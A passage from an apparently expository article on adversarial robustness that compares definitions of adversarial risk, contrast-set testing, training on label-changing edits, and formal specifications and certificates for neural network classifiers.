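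Their remedy gives each training example $x_i$ its own radius, a fixed fraction $c$ of the distance to the nearest example with another label:

$$r_i = c\cdot\min_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert$$

With $c \le 1/2$, balls around examples of different classes can't overlap, so the requirement never demands two labels for the same point. One can then train on random points from each ball, giving them the label of the example at its centre. Chowdhury and Urner prove that if each input determines its label, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way still approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow. However, the number of examples needed in the proof grows exponentially with the dimension. Chowdhury and Urner develop the argument further in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

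Avoiding contradictions within the dataset doesn't guarantee that labels stay correct. On MNIST, $c = 1/2$ would give every training digit an l-infinity radius of at least 0.37, which is too large according to the human labels. A smaller $c$ would help, but choosing it requires the same human judgments as choosing a single radius.

### Changing what counts as an error

Another option is to keep the radius and stop punishing a classifier for being right. Suggala and colleagues do this by limiting the attacker to changes that preserve the label. Their definition uses a base classifier $g$, which for photographs would be human vision:

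$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\substack{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq g(x)\} - \mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq g(x)\}\Big]$$

The subtraction removes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, which already count towards standard error. If no classifier is more accurate than $g$, accuracy and robustness don't conflict at any radius, because $g$ has the lowest possible standard error and no adversarial error. Robust training may still be necessary. For example, Suggala and colleagues describe a classifier whose standard error is within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible, but which an attacker can fool on at least 95% of inputs without changing their correct labels.

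Chowdhury and Urner instead compare the classifier with a reference classifier $h^*$ that is as accurate as possible. In regions without data, $h^*$ assigns the label of the nearest class. An input counts as an error if the classifier mislabels it, or if the classifier's label stays constant over a smaller ball around the input than the label from $h^*$ does. This definition needs no fixed radius.

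That last choice matters, as the earlier one-dimensional example shows. The data are at +1 and −3 and the correct label is the sign, but the nearest-class rule switches at −1 instead of 0. The table applies each definition to that rule and to the correct one, with a radius of 1.5 where a definition requires one.

| What counts as an error | What the evaluator must know | Switches at −1 | Switches at 0 (correct) |
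|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer in the ball that differs from the original label | The original labels | 0% | 50% |
| Any answer in the ball that differs from the right label there | The oracle's label throughout the ball | 50% | 0% |
| Suggala and colleagues: a wrong answer after a change that preserves the label | The oracle's label throughout the ball | 0% | 0% |
| Chowdhury and Urner: a smaller constant ball than the reference classifier has | The data distribution | 0% | 50% |

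The definition of Suggala and colleagues no longer penalizes the correct classifier, but it can't detect excessive invariance because it excludes every change that alters the label. The definition of Chowdhury and Urner still ranks the wrong classifier above the correct one here. They allow other choices of $h^*$, and choosing the oracle would reverse the ranking, but the evaluator would then need the oracle again.

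Only the definition in the second row catches both kinds of error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) uses it by default and treats the others as possible approximations when the right label at the changed point is unknown. It seems most sensible to read an ordinary robust accuracy score as such an approximation, which is good only when the radius is small enough.

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of adversarial risk, as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) observes. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) still counts an error whenever an attacker can move an input into the opposite class. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes the loss of accuracy to requiring a constant output around each input. It proposes local equivariance instead, which requires the output to change with the correct answer.

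### Training on changes that matter

A better requirement can also come from the training data. In the artificial dataset of Tramèr and colleagues, the overly robust feature $x_2$ predicts the label only because the dataset has too little variation. Randomizing $x_2$ during training would make it useless and force the network to rely on $x_1$, the feature that the oracle uses.

For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues approximated this by letting the training attack rotate and shift each digit slightly before adding l-infinity noise. As the radius grew towards 0.4, it became harder to train networks to be robust to both the spatial changes and the noise. The fall in robust accuracy is useful because it shows when the radius is too large, which would otherwise go unnoticed. The augmentation reduced excessive invariance but didn't remove it.

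One can also train directly on images whose correct label has changed. Rauter and colleagues found that this works better during adversarial training than after it. When they continued training the adversarially trained network on their 500 human-labelled invariance examples, agreement with people rose by 9 points to 67.0%, but robust accuracy fell by 37 points to 52.1%. Training on adversarial and invariance examples together gave higher agreement (71.0%) and higher robust accuracy (79.0%).

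Whether that compromise is worthwhile depends on the attacks one expects. By their calculation, the jointly trained network classifies more attacked images correctly than the other networks if between 43% and 90% of the attacks are invariance attacks. Below that range plain adversarial training is better, and above it ordinary training is. The results fluctuated a lot during training. At one point the network reached 76% agreement and 87% robust accuracy, but choosing the point with the best test results makes a method look better than it is.

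In text, the balanced training of Chen and colleagues adds two terms to the ordinary loss. With $x_s$ and $x_a$ for the synonym and antonym versions of a sentence, and $d$ for the distance between the network's internal representations, the added terms are

$$\alpha\, d(x, x_s) + \beta\max\big(0,\; m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

The margin $m$ is 1 on a distance scale from 0 to 1. If the synonym and antonym versions both lie at a distance of 0.2 from the original, the synonym term is $0.2\alpha$, while the antonym term is $0.8\beta$ and pushes the antonym version away. Ordinary robust training has no equivalent of the antonym term.

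### Testing both sides

Standard robustness tests include only changes that shouldn't affect the right answer. They could also include changes that should affect it, similar to the contrast sets that *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed for language tasks. Experts create a contrast set by making several small edits to a test example, usually so that the right answer changes.

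The motive was a gap in the data like the one that hides excessive invariance on MNIST. In one popular dataset of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence logically follows from the other. A model can use these words as a cue and still do well on the test set, because the test set has the same gap.

A two-sided test combines contrast sets with edits that preserve the answer. One of the examples from Gardner and colleagues is a sentence about an astronaut whose career "followed a normal progression once she was picked", and the task is to say which event came first. The table adds two harmless edits and the answers of two imaginary models:

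| Wording | Right answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "once she was picked" (original) | picked | picked | picked |
| "after she was picked" | picked | picked | picked |
| "once she was chosen" | picked | picked | followed |
| "before she was picked" | followed | picked | followed |

Model A answers correctly after every harmless edit but not after the edit that changes the correct answer. Model B gets that edit right but gives a wrong answer when a word is replaced with a synonym. Both are 75% accurate, so average accuracy doesn't distinguish them, and Model A would score perfectly on a test made up of only the first three rows. It's better to report accuracy separately for the two kinds of edit, along with the share of groups in which every answer is right, which Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency. Both models have a contrast consistency of zero on this group.

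Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models performed up to 25% worse on them than on the original test sets. For many of the datasets, about a week of one person's work produced around 1,000 examples. They advise against choosing edits by looking at a model's answers, because the test would then reflect that model's quirks. They also warn that a contrast set can expose errors in a model's decision boundary but can't prove the boundary correct, since nobody can label every input near an example.

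The edits have to allow models to perform differently. When Chen and colleagues tried adding toxic words to harmless comments, the attack succeeded almost every time, and they dropped the task because it left no trade-off to study. For images, the digits that Tramèr and colleagues published already provide label-changing examples for MNIST. Rauter and colleagues recommend that papers on new defences report results on such examples.

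### Requirements that aren't balls around data

Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of software, have looked for requirements that cover more than small neighbourhoods. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai et al., 2018) surveys the options. Some networks have natural input-output rules. For example, a network that assesses loan applications shouldn't reject one applicant and accept another who is identical except for a lower income.

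Such rules are also partial specifications, which *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) describes as necessary conditions for a system to be correct. A necessary condition can be easy to meet. A network that rejects every applicant satisfies the income rule, just as a network that always answers "cat" satisfies local robustness.

Because a formal specification for perception is so hard to write, Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead. For example, an automatic braking system should keep a moving car at least a distance $\Delta$ from any obstacle, a requirement that can be stated without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Specifying the whole system also makes it possible to separate mistakes that matter from those that don't. However, the system's requirement doesn't directly give a requirement for the network inside it.

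They also propose measuring similarity between scenes instead of images. If $s$ is a description of a scene and $R(s)$ the image that a renderer makes from it, the requirement is

$$s \approx s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s'))$$

Two images with nearly the same pixels but different objects come from different descriptions, so this requirement need not force them to share a label. Someone still has to decide which descriptions count as similar. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues) proposes using simulators to build formal specifications for perception, which fits this idea.

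Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, base the requirement on the network's activations. For each class, they record which units are active, or inactive, on at least 99% of its training images. They then try to prove that every input with this activation pattern receives the class's label. For the digit 1 in MNIST, the proof succeeded, and the pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1 (84%) and no test images of other digits. Certified balls around training images covered no test images, because test images lie much further from training images than any radius that can be verified.

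Geng and colleagues later looked for patterns with as few units as possible, which cover more unseen inputs. They describe any input covered by a verified pattern as provably belonging to the class, but the proof shows only that the network assigns it to that class. A specification taken from a network can therefore inherit that network's excessive invariance. For example, if the network can't distinguish a 1 from a faint 4 drawn over it, both images may share the pattern, and the proof will then cover both.

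Taking the requirement from an independent source avoids this problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses separately trained "specification networks" to represent properties that nobody can write down, and suggests that regulators could supply these networks. Any mistakes the networks make become part of the requirement. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives requirements from existing algorithms for the same task, which experts can check against what they know. This works for tasks that already have good algorithms, such as controlling network congestion, but not for tasks like recognizing cats.

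### What a certificate proves

A certificate guarantees that a network is right throughout a ball only if its answer at the centre is right and the right label is the same throughout the ball.

Certified accuracy accounts for whether the prediction on the unperturbed input is correct, because it counts only test images that the network classifies correctly. In use, there is no label to check the prediction against, and a network can be stable and wrong. Merkli, Bielik and colleagues, in *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, found that robustly trained models are often both robust and inaccurate on many inputs, which gives a false sense of safety. They train networks to be robust only where the networks are accurate, so that a lack of robustness can be a reason to withhold an answer.

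No verification software checks whether the right label stays the same, since the software has no access to the oracle. Human labels can provide an estimate. If a share $c$ of test inputs is correctly labelled and certified, and a share $m$ keeps its right label throughout the ball, then the network is right everywhere in the ball for at least

$$c + m - 1$$

of the inputs. With $c = 87\%$ and $m = 99\%$, that is 86%. For the MNIST network at a radius of 0.4, $m$ is at most about 12%, and the sum is below zero, so the certificate guarantees nothing about correct answers. Since people can miss label-changing edits, an estimate of $m$ from their searches is likely to be too high, and so is any guarantee based on it.
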